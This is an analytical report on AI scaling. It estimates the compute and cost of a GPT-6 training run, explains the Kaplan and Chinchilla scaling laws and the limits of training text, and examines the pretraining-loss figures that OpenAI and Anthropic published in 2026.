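A Blackwell rack costs about $4 million, including its share of the data centre, so buying the equipment would cost about $5.6 billion. The length of the training run is the weakest assumption. If Alan Thompson's dates are right and the whole cluster ran throughout, pretraining alone took about twice as long as assumed, so the table gives both cases.

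| | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 216 million | 432 million |
| Rental price of the run | $650 million | $1.3 billion |
| Amortised cost of the run | about $0.5 billion | about $1 billion |
| Purchase price of the racks | $5.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8e26 | 1.6e27 |
| Multiple of GPT-4's training compute | 39 | 78 |

The amortised cost uses the same depreciation rate as for GPT-4 and adds 9% of the total for electricity. This estimate is probably a little high, because the $4 million includes buildings, which keep their value longer than chips. None of the figures includes the cost of experiments or staff.

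Comparing the illustration with Grok 4 suggests that it is at least the right order of magnitude. In the 90-day case, OpenAI uses slightly fewer chip-hours than Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, on chips about two and a half times as fast, to reach 1.6 times the compute. The true ratio may be larger, given the doubts about Grok 4's figures.

Other errors could change the result substantially. OpenAI may have done much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which runs about twice as fast on these chips and would raise the total, or brought the cluster into use gradually, which would lower it. "More than 100,000" might also mean 110,000 or 150,000. But no plausible correction brings the run near the 2e29 FLOP of the hundredfold convention, which would take the cluster in the illustration more than 60 years. The illustration's 8e26 FLOP is also below the 1e27 that Transformer gave as the compute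 GPT-5 would have needed to stay on trend. If each hundredfold increase in compute counts as one whole version number, a model with 39 times GPT-4's compute would be a "GPT-4.8".

### Which forecasts held

Epoch correctly forecast that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. At 40% utilisation, Epoch's ranges for the chips and duration of GPT-4.5's run imply 1.2e26 to 5.7e26 FLOP. Judging by its chip count, Astra's run would have passed the top of that range in about 66 days. The forecast was easy to check because it compared two named models and left out the price, but without a price it was of little help to anyone planning a budget.

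It is unclear whether Amodei meant the cost of a training run or of the cluster. If he meant a run, his timetable was too fast. Even Grok 4 cost only about half a billion dollars, and Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 had cost slightly less. A $10 billion run would cost 8 to 15 times as much as GPT-6 in the illustration, and if costs keep tripling every year, the first one would come in 2028 or early 2029. If he meant the cluster, the forecast looks much better, since xAI had over $7 billion of hardware at Colossus by June 2025.

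Extrapolating past growth in training costs predicted GPT-6's cost fairly well, and came far closer than any forecast that started from the size the name seemed to imply. Cottier and colleagues' growth rate of 2.4 times a year implies an amortised cost of about $830 million by September 2026, and the illustration gives between $0.5 billion and $1 billion on the same basis. Epoch's tripling line gives $1.7 billion for 2026, somewhat above the illustration's rental price of $0.65 billion to $1.3 billion. The duration of the run is too uncertain to show which growth rate was more accurate.

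GPT-6 is not a test of Alexander's $75 billion forecast, because he said in advance that the figure should not apply to a smaller model sold under the same name. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, so its final training run probably cost under $500 million. That would make the $2.5 billion from which he extrapolated at least five times too high for the model OpenAI released as GPT-5. He was more accurate when he predicted on Astral Codex Ten that, if nobody paid for a giant leap, there would be "a lot of GPT-5.1s and GPT-5.2s" before anyone built the next full generation. OpenAI released versions 5.1 to 5.6 before GPT-6, and the next full generation, as Alexander defined it, has still not arrived.

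The two prices from April 2025 are for 2028, so it is too early to judge either, but the $6 billion forecast has passed an interim check. Growth from $6 billion in 2028 to $130 billion in 2031 is about 2.8 times a year, and extrapolating backwards at that rate gives roughly $770 million for 2026, well within the range of the illustration. This check does not test whether $6 billion will buy 250,000 times GPT-4's effective compute in 2028, which depends on a quantity that nobody can observe directly.

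The $360 billion was the price of doing 2e29 FLOP in four months, offered as a reason to think that developers would not do so by 2028. The construction plans known so far support that conclusion. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, a run of 2e29 FLOP would occupy the whole site for about three and a half years. A developer could join several sites together, and OpenAI has some 400,000 more chips on the way, but four times the hardware behind Astra is far short of the 250 times that such a run would need.

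## What scaling laws predict from more compute

The best-known scaling law predicts that ten times the compute eliminates about 30% of the pretraining loss that training can remove. At GPT-4's scale, that is only about 2% of the total loss. Researchers fitted the law to models far smaller than GPT-4, and it assumes that the developer always has enough new text.

### How researchers make a scaling law

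Nobody can afford to train a frontier model several times to find the best size for it, so developers train many small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the size they plan to build. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues did this with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens of text. Loss followed a power law in compute with an exponent of −0.050, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by 11%. They saw no sign of the trend ending, but noted that it must flatten before loss reaches zero.

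Training compute is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where C is measured in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most new compute on larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) attributes this advice partly to how Kaplan's team set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Training works best when the learning rate falls to a low value just as training ends, but Kaplan's team used the same schedule for runs of every length, so they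 overestimated the loss of models trained on less text.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP, and trained models of different sizes at each. A small model with a lot of text and a large model with little text both did worse than a model in between, which showed the best size for that budget. They also fitted a single formula to all their results:

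L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as parameters and text increase. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

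The formula implied that Gopher, an earlier model from the same laboratory, was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes the formula's second term about 0.05 and its third about 0.22. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the two terms are about 0.09 and 0.14, so the predicted loss falls from 1.97 to 1.92. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

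### Ten times and a hundred times the compute

For a given amount of compute, loss is lowest where shifting a little compute from parameters to text, or back, no longer helps. With C = 6ND, that point is where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

and putting these back into the formula gives

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

L − E is the reducible loss, the part that more training can remove. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, it is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.15. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and a hundred times the compute removes about half.

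Two years later, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly, because Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponents too coarsely and their fitting software had stopped before it reached the best values. Hoffmann's team confirmed the software problem, which also explained why their margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

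The corrected values are E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.18, so ten times the compute removes 34% of it and a hundred times removes 56%. The original paper's formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The corrected formula resolves this contradiction by giving about 20.

The table applies both formulas, with unrounded values, to larger amounts of compute.

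| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2e25 (GPT-4) | 1.823 | 1.901 |
| 2e26 | 1.784 | 1.873 |
| 8e26 (the 90-day illustration for GPT-6) | 1.767 | 1.860 |
| 2e27 | 1.757 | 1.854 |
| 2e29 ("GPT-6" by the hundredfold convention) | 1.725 | 1.833 |
| Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 |

These figures show how flat the curve has become, though they are not estimates of the losses of OpenAI's models, which were trained on different text with better methods. The corrected formula has a steeper exponent but predicts smaller gains from here on, because its floor is higher and leaves less loss to remove. Increasing compute tenfold from GPT-4's level lowers the loss by 0.039 in the original formula and by 0.028 in the corrected one. The standard error on the corrected floor, E, is 0.03, about as large as the gain from that tenfold increase.

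### Are these returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that the charts in Kaplan's paper look encouraging because both axes are logarithmic. On the compute chart, loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. Computer scientists seldom consider a method practical if the compute it needs grows much faster than the third power. Ord thinks better algorithms don't change this, because they divide the compute required by some factor but leave the exponent the same. He told 80,000 Hours that halving the error again would take another millionfold increase in compute.

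Ord is right that returns diminish in the economist's sense. With an exponent of −0.15, each further FLOP lowers the loss about a fourteenth as much after a tenfold increase in compute. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a note on the writer Gwern's website, takes this for granted and uses "diminishing returns" only in the engineers' sense.

The 20th-power figure, however, depends on measuring total loss with a law that has no floor, or minimum loss. Hoffmann's formula has one, so no amount of compute can halve a loss of 1.82. Halving the part above the floor takes about 90 times the compute, or about 50 times in the corrected version. Measured this way, the compute required grows as roughly the sixth power of accuracy, which is still steep. Ord also notes that Hoffmann's loss curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling, but a floor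 alone would produce such a bend.

In *Three Observations*, a blog post from February 2025, Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Each tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of intelligence. Whether this agrees with the scaling laws depends on how one defines intelligence. If intelligence is measured by the fall in loss, the gains shrink, from 0.039 for the first tenfold increase after GPT-4 to 0.027 for the second and 0.019 for the third. If each 30% cut in reducible loss counts as an equal gain in intelligence, Altman's statement follows from the power law.

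Altman's case for spending more also rests on the claim that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence is "super-exponential". If each step costs ten times as much as the one before, value must grow more than tenfold per step for each larger run to be a better investment than the last, and if value only triples, costs will eventually overtake it. Super-exponential growth would eventually pass the tenfold mark, but Altman offers no measurements of value, and he runs a company that depends on such investment. Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* allows that Altman could be right, since financial returns might grow much faster than technical measures of quality. That would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

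A small fall in loss may matter a great deal, because loss is an average per token and small differences compound over a long text. A model whose loss is 0.039 lower assigns, on average, about 10^17 times as much probability to a passage of 1,000 tokens. Abilities can also appear long after the loss begins to fall. The open research project Marin trained a series of models called Delphi with steadily more compute. The notes for one of them, Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, report that test scores stay near chance below about 1e21 FLOP, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises a similar possibility for the cost of running models. A $100,000 query might be worth its price if it solved a research problem that a $100 query could not, though the essay leaves open how often that happens.

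In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that the link between predicting web text better and doing mathematics better weakens as models grow. A model trained on web pages learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before it learns advanced mathematics, which is rare online. Developers can strengthen the link by choosing text closer to the skills they want, and Millidge thinks this explains much of why small recent models outperform huge old ones. He says clear scaling laws exist only for loss on a fixed kind of text, so changing the text changes the scaling law. How much a given fall in loss improves a model's skills therefore depends heavily on the text it was trained on.

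### How far the curve can be trusted

The largest fixed budget Hoffmann and colleagues used was 3e21 FLOP, and even the GPT-4 row of the table is nearly 7,000 times larger. They had only two large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, to check their predictions against. They also saw the best model size grow more slowly at high compute than a power law implies.

Marin has since provided a much cleaner test by publishing a forecast of its largest Delphi model's final loss before training the model. The model has 25 billion parameters and took 1e23 FLOP to train. The forecast was based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and it was within 0.2% of the result. At this scale, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to an error of only about 9% in compute under Hoffmann's formula. But Marin followed one carefully tuned recipe throughout, and its largest run used only a two-hundredth of GPT-4's compute.

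Other forecasts made in the usual way may have been accurate by luck. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs, fitted Hoffmann's formula to each by the standard procedure, and then searched for other values of the five constants that matched the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most and least optimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this difference arose because the fitting software had stopped short of the best answer, as Hoffmann's had. But better software does not remove the problem. In an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

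These results are compatible with Marin's because the curve is flat, so a forecast can be very close on loss and still be badly wrong about the compute needed to reach a particular target. At GPT-4's scale, a 2% error in predicted loss is equivalent to a tenfold error in compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that the uncertainty grows each time compute is multiplied again, and that having to estimate the floor increases it further.

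The prediction also depends on which small runs developers choose. Many save money by testing only one ratio of text to parameters, such as 20 tokens per parameter. Parameters and text then grow together, and because their exponents are nearly equal, the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that this makes extrapolation unstable.

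Hoffmann's formula may need correcting. It treats parameters and text as separate contributions, but the runs behind *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) showed that extra text helps large models more than small ones. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula that links parameters and text. When fitted to a full set of runs, the two formulas predicted the most distant models about equally well, but when fitted to a restricted set, Hoffmann's had about six times the error.

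### When new text runs short

With the corrected exponents, developers need about three times as much text to make the best use of ten times the compute. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so they would need to double their text every year. The supply of web text grows by only 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

The corrected formula also estimates the effect of running out of training text. A model with GPT-4's compute and the best balance of parameters and text would have about 445 billion parameters and train on 7.5 trillion tokens. The table shows how much of that model's reducible loss a developer could remove with and without more text.

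| Increase in compute | Text grows with compute | Text stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 34% | 28% |
| 100 times | 56% | 41% |
| 10,000 times | 81% | 49% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 51% |

Without new training text, the first tenfold increase in compute achieves almost as much as it would with new text, because a larger model makes better use of the same text. The shortage of text matters more with each further increase. Unlimited compute without new text achieves less than a hundredfold increase with new text.

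Even the right-hand column is optimistic for ordinary training methods. Kim and colleagues trained increasingly large models on just 200 million tokens, repeating the text as many times as was useful. Eventually the models began to memorise the text, and their loss on new text rose. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Hoffmann's formula cannot describe this because in it, adding parameters always lowers the loss.

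Kim and colleagues remedied this with much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and discourages memorising. At about 30 times the usual strength, loss again fell steadily with size, towards an estimated floor of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered that floor to 3.27. The best combination of methods reached the same loss as the standard recipe with about a fifth as much text. Kim and colleagues predict that this advantage will persist with more text, but GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 65,000 times as many tokens as the models in their main experiments.

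Earlier research, summarised in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), found that repeating text for the first few passes is nearly as good as using new text, but that the benefit then drops sharply. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) warns that further passes can do harm. To measure the effect, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on repeated or paraphrased text. They replaced D in Hoffmann's formula with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η is the value of one such token relative to a new one.

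The value of η fell as D′ grew, so the total benefit levelled off, and did so sooner for larger models. By their fitted constants, repetition can give a model with 600 million parameters and 20 new tokens per parameter at most the equivalent of four times its original text in additional data. For 7 billion parameters, the limit is about one and a half times. Paraphrasing worked best for the smallest models, and they expect it to be ineffective from 7 billion parameters upwards. The figures for 7 billion are extrapolated from models less than a tenth of that size, and frontier models are larger still. If the pattern holds, repetition and paraphrasing will help the largest models least, although those models are the most short of text.

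Results for training on text written by AI models are mixed. According to a theoretical result known as strong model collapse, even a small share of synthetic text can leave an error that more data cannot remove. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) starts from this result. Experimental results have been more encouraging. Qin and colleagues cite a controlled study in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made training 5 to 10 times faster. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), models trained on synthetic mathematical text followed a predictable curve, but their improvement levelled off at around 300 billion tokens, a small fraction of the 7.5 trillion in the example above.

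## Pretraining loss measured at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In 2026 it began to fall about seven times as fast. Outsiders learned this only in November 2026, when OpenAI published losses for 13 models. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. The figures contradict the widespread belief that pretraining had stopped yielding gains. But neither company has published the compute used for each model, so outsiders cannot check how closely the models followed a scaling law.

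### The plateau debate of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave encouraging evidence about scaling. OpenAI had fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve correctly predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code. OpenAI published no such figures for its newer models for more than three years afterwards, so people debated pretraining without them.

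The debate over diminishing returns intensified in November 2024, when The Information, a technology news site, reported on Orion, the model OpenAI was then building to succeed GPT-4. Some employees who had tried Orion thought it was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3, and that it was not reliably better than GPT-4 at tasks such as coding. Within days, Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman responded on X that "there is no wall".

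The most prominent sceptic was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left in 2024 to start his own company. He told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS machine learning conference that December, he predicted that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end". He reasoned that computers keep improving but the supply of text does not grow, because there is only one internet.

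The employees judged what Orion could do, and Sutskever, speaking in Vancouver, forecast a shortage of data. Neither gave a measured loss, so their statements could not show that a model's loss was higher than its scaling law predicted.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and warned that it would not do especially well on benchmarks. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million tokens of input, 30 times its price for GPT-4o, the smaller model that most customers were using. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. But on a hard mathematics competition it scored 36.7%, while o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, scored 87.3%. Many commentators concluded that a much larger pretraining run had improved the model very little. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5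 to developers that July, and in August it released GPT-5, which was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5.

But GPT-4.5's reception was weak evidence about scaling laws. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chips and training time imply that it used 6 to 28 times GPT-4's compute. Hoffmann's formula predicts that this increase would cut the reducible loss by between a quarter and two fifths. A model could meet that prediction and still disappoint customers who compared it with a reasoning model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, was among those who disagreed with the sceptics at the time. He recalls in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) that he said throughout 2025 that pretraining had not stalled but had become boring, because reinforcement learning was getting most of the attention.

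### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses on 22 November 2026. He wanted AI developers to adopt shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, and to pause at each limit until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he acknowledges that the numbers show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent.

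The losses are for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. OpenAI measured them all on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the values Pachocki gives in his text and the abilities he associates with them. The first of the table's two middle columns converts each loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain, and the second converts it into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token.

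| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent number of choices | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | under 2.2 | over 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
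| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

These losses are about half what Hoffmann's formula gives for the same compute, mainly because code is more repetitive than web text. Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in probability. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 1,000-token program about 10^65 times as much probability as GPT-4 does.

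In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on Pachocki's chart, although almost three years separate the two models. In that time OpenAI's models went from writing short programs to working through long projects, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from post-training and from letting models reason for longer.

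GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. OpenAI's subsequent models therefore did not match GPT-4.5's gain in prediction until 2026, although many people had taken that model as proof of a plateau. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. He sees a huge drop in loss between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and a further drop to a model that OpenAI has not released.

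OpenAI's post describes a steep acceleration in 2026, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Two days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. METR fitted two straight lines to the losses, joined at the date that best matched the data, February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR left the unreleased model out of the fit.

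The loss falls by 0.12 in about nine months at the faster rate, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

The factor of seven is less certain than the change of direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's own range is roughly 4 to 10, depending on how it fits the trend. The later line is based on a few models from less than a year, and the earlier one depends heavily on GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as METR's line falls from 2022 to February 2026. Starting the line at GPT-4 would probably flatten it further and make the acceleration look even greater.

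A user of the forum LessWrong thinks the chart makes an ordinary recovery look mysterious (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). The user writes that OpenAI had famously failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the break coincides with Spud, a model from around March 2026 that Greg Brockman had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this is right, the fast decline after February is partly catching up, and there is no reason to expect it to continue at the same rate.

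### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026, in a reply to Pachocki by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows the two companies' curves side by side, and loss falls over time in both.

According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's stayed relatively flat. If so, the flat period reflects something particular to OpenAI, because a general limit on pretraining should have held back both companies.

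Only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared, because the companies measured their models on different text. The same model can have a loss of 0.8 on tidy code and 2 on forum posts. Even the ranking of models may change from one kind of text to another, which is why Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a test that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code.

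Using the same text would not be enough either, because loss is an average per token and each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total error of 900. The model whose tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.9, while the model whose tokenizer cuts it into 900 longer tokens has a loss of 1.0. The software writer Andrew O'Shei gives this as one of his reasons for rejecting Pachocki's proposal in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026). Developers could avoid this particular problem by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead.

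Kaplan's main reservation is that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability, but hardly changed their loss. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Pachocki agrees that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss.

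Loss and ability have therefore sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that frontier ECI scores began to rise faster at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, another LessWrong user looked at each company separately and found that each had sped up once.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
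|---|---|---|
| ECI | Rises about twice as fast from the middle or end of 2024 | Rises about twice as fast from late 2025 |
| Pretraining loss | Falls about seven times as fast from February 2026 | Seems to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly |

OpenAI's ability scores thus accelerated while its loss was almost flat. When OpenAI's loss started to fall quickly, METR saw no matching change in ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. This counts against treating loss as a direct measure of intelligence. On 5 December, METR proposed an explanation in a research note that had less review than its regular reports. Models may also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. The benchmarks behind both indices allow many tokens, so a model that uses them well can score highly even with a mediocre loss. OpenAI's models may have relied more on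 this skill in some years and more on pretraining in others.

### Objections to the measurements

OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period the chart covers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o introduced one with about 200,000. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change.

If it did not, the new tokenizer probably raised the measured loss rather than lowered it, because a larger vocabulary tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. For example, if the new tokenizer cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. The change could have hidden some progress between 2023 and 2025. It cannot explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Even then, the newest tokenizer would have to cut the same code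 into 20% more tokens to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 without any better prediction.

A second weakness is that the held-out set is small, as OpenAI admits. Chance matters less here than in an opinion poll, because every model predicts the same tokens, so an unusually difficult file raises every model's loss. The lack of variety is a bigger problem, because all of the text comes from one company's programmers, who have their own habits and libraries. A model could get better at predicting this text without getting better at much else.

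That could easily happen if OpenAI changed what it trained on. Raschka expects some future gains from work as mundane as deciding how much code to include in the training text. A developer that doubled the share of code would lower its loss on code even with the same compute, and might raise its loss on other kinds of text. For this reason, Jerry Han and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ruled out loss on a fixed set of text when they compared models trained on different data in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They used benchmark scores instead, although those are noisier.

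The mathematical results are some evidence that the improvement at OpenAI went beyond code. Pachocki reports that solutions to long-open problems began to appear one after another as soon as staff switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. But that model had presumably also gone through a lot of reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how much the lower loss contributed to its success.

KIberblick notes that Google DeepMind researchers showed mathematically in January 2026 that a model with lower loss can be less accurate. Suppose a text has four tokens with two possibilities each. A cautious model gives the correct token a probability of 0.45 every time, so its top choice is always wrong, but its average loss is only 0.80. A confident model gives the correct token 0.9 in three cases and 0.02 in the fourth. Its top choice is right three times out of four, yet its average loss is 1.06,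 because the one confident mistake adds so much to the total. Such extreme cases are unlikely to dominate a real codebase, but they show that loss depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy as well as on how often it is right.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but does not rule it out. Anthropic's curve, which appeared after this exchange, is some evidence against Ord's explanation, because a quirk of OpenAI's code or tokenizer could not have made another company's loss fall faster on different text. But the acceleration is less clear at Anthropic, so an artefact could still be exaggerating the acceleration at OpenAI.

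Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of release or evaluation dates. On that chart, GPT-5 would move to the left of GPT-4.5, and models that share a base, or have bases of similar size, would bunch together. Dates are a poor substitute for FLOP because OpenAI's compute did not grow steadily from one model to the next. Much of the apparent plateau of almost three years might shrink to a cluster of models with nearly the same amount of pretraining.

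### Whether pretraining fell below the trend

Returns have diminished in the engineers' sense if losses are higher than the scaling law predicts. Testing this requires knowing each model's compute and the floor of the loss curve. OpenAI has published neither, and Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the floor.

A rough calculation shows how much the predicted loss depends on the floor. It is unclear which model had the loss of 0.76, though gw guesses from the chart's labels that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an unreleased model with the same pretraining, produced one of the mathematical results. If the model with the 0.76 loss had 39 times GPT-4's compute, as in the 90-day illustration for GPT-6, its reducible loss would be 43% lower than GPT-4's by Hoffmann's formula. The table applies that cut to the part of GPT-4's 0.91 loss that lies above each of four possible floors.

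| Assumed floor for OpenAI's code | Predicted loss at 39 times GPT-4's compute | A measured loss of 0.76 would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.69 | Much worse than predicted |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | Worse than predicted |
| 0.56 | 0.76 | As predicted |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | Better than predicted |

The same measurement can therefore mean that pretraining is well behind its trend or ahead of it. With 78 times GPT-4's compute, as in the 180-day illustration, the floor at which the model exactly meets the prediction rises to 0.60. Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, so he must think the floor is lower, but that still leaves too wide a range to choose between the rows. The exponent is also uncertain because Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it from much smaller models and a different kind of text.

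Even an exact match between the measured loss and the scaling law's prediction would be hard to interpret. A scaling law describes models built the same way from the same kind of data, and OpenAI changed its methods and data many times between 2023 and 2026. Better methods could have lowered the loss enough to hide a smaller-than-predicted return on the extra compute.

The measured losses weigh against the stronger claim from the plateau debate, that more pretraining had stopped lowering the loss. GPT-4.5, the one clearly larger pretraining run of its period, had a lower loss than the smaller models around it. Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's barely changed. OpenAI's largest run to date, in 2026, reached a loss well below GPT-4's. The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 coincided with OpenAI's focus on post-training and, if gw is right, its failure to make larger pretraining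 runs work.

If one of the richest AI companies needed two years to get a larger run to work, the sceptics were right that scaling up pretraining was harder in practice than a smooth curve suggests. A chart of models that OpenAI chose to release would also probably leave out any large run it abandoned. The new figures don't refute Sutskever's argument about data either, because a developer can lower its loss for some time by using better text or making better use of the text it has. OpenAI could answer most of these doubts by publishing the compute behind each of the 13 losses, together with the loss its own scaling law had predicted, as it did for GPT-4 in 2023.

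## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as other uses of compute

OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while their pretraining loss barely changed, because the company had found two other uses for compute. It trained its pretrained models further with reinforcement learning, and it let them reason for longer before answering. Reinforcement learning at first produced large gains with little compute, but that advantage disappears as it is scaled up. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

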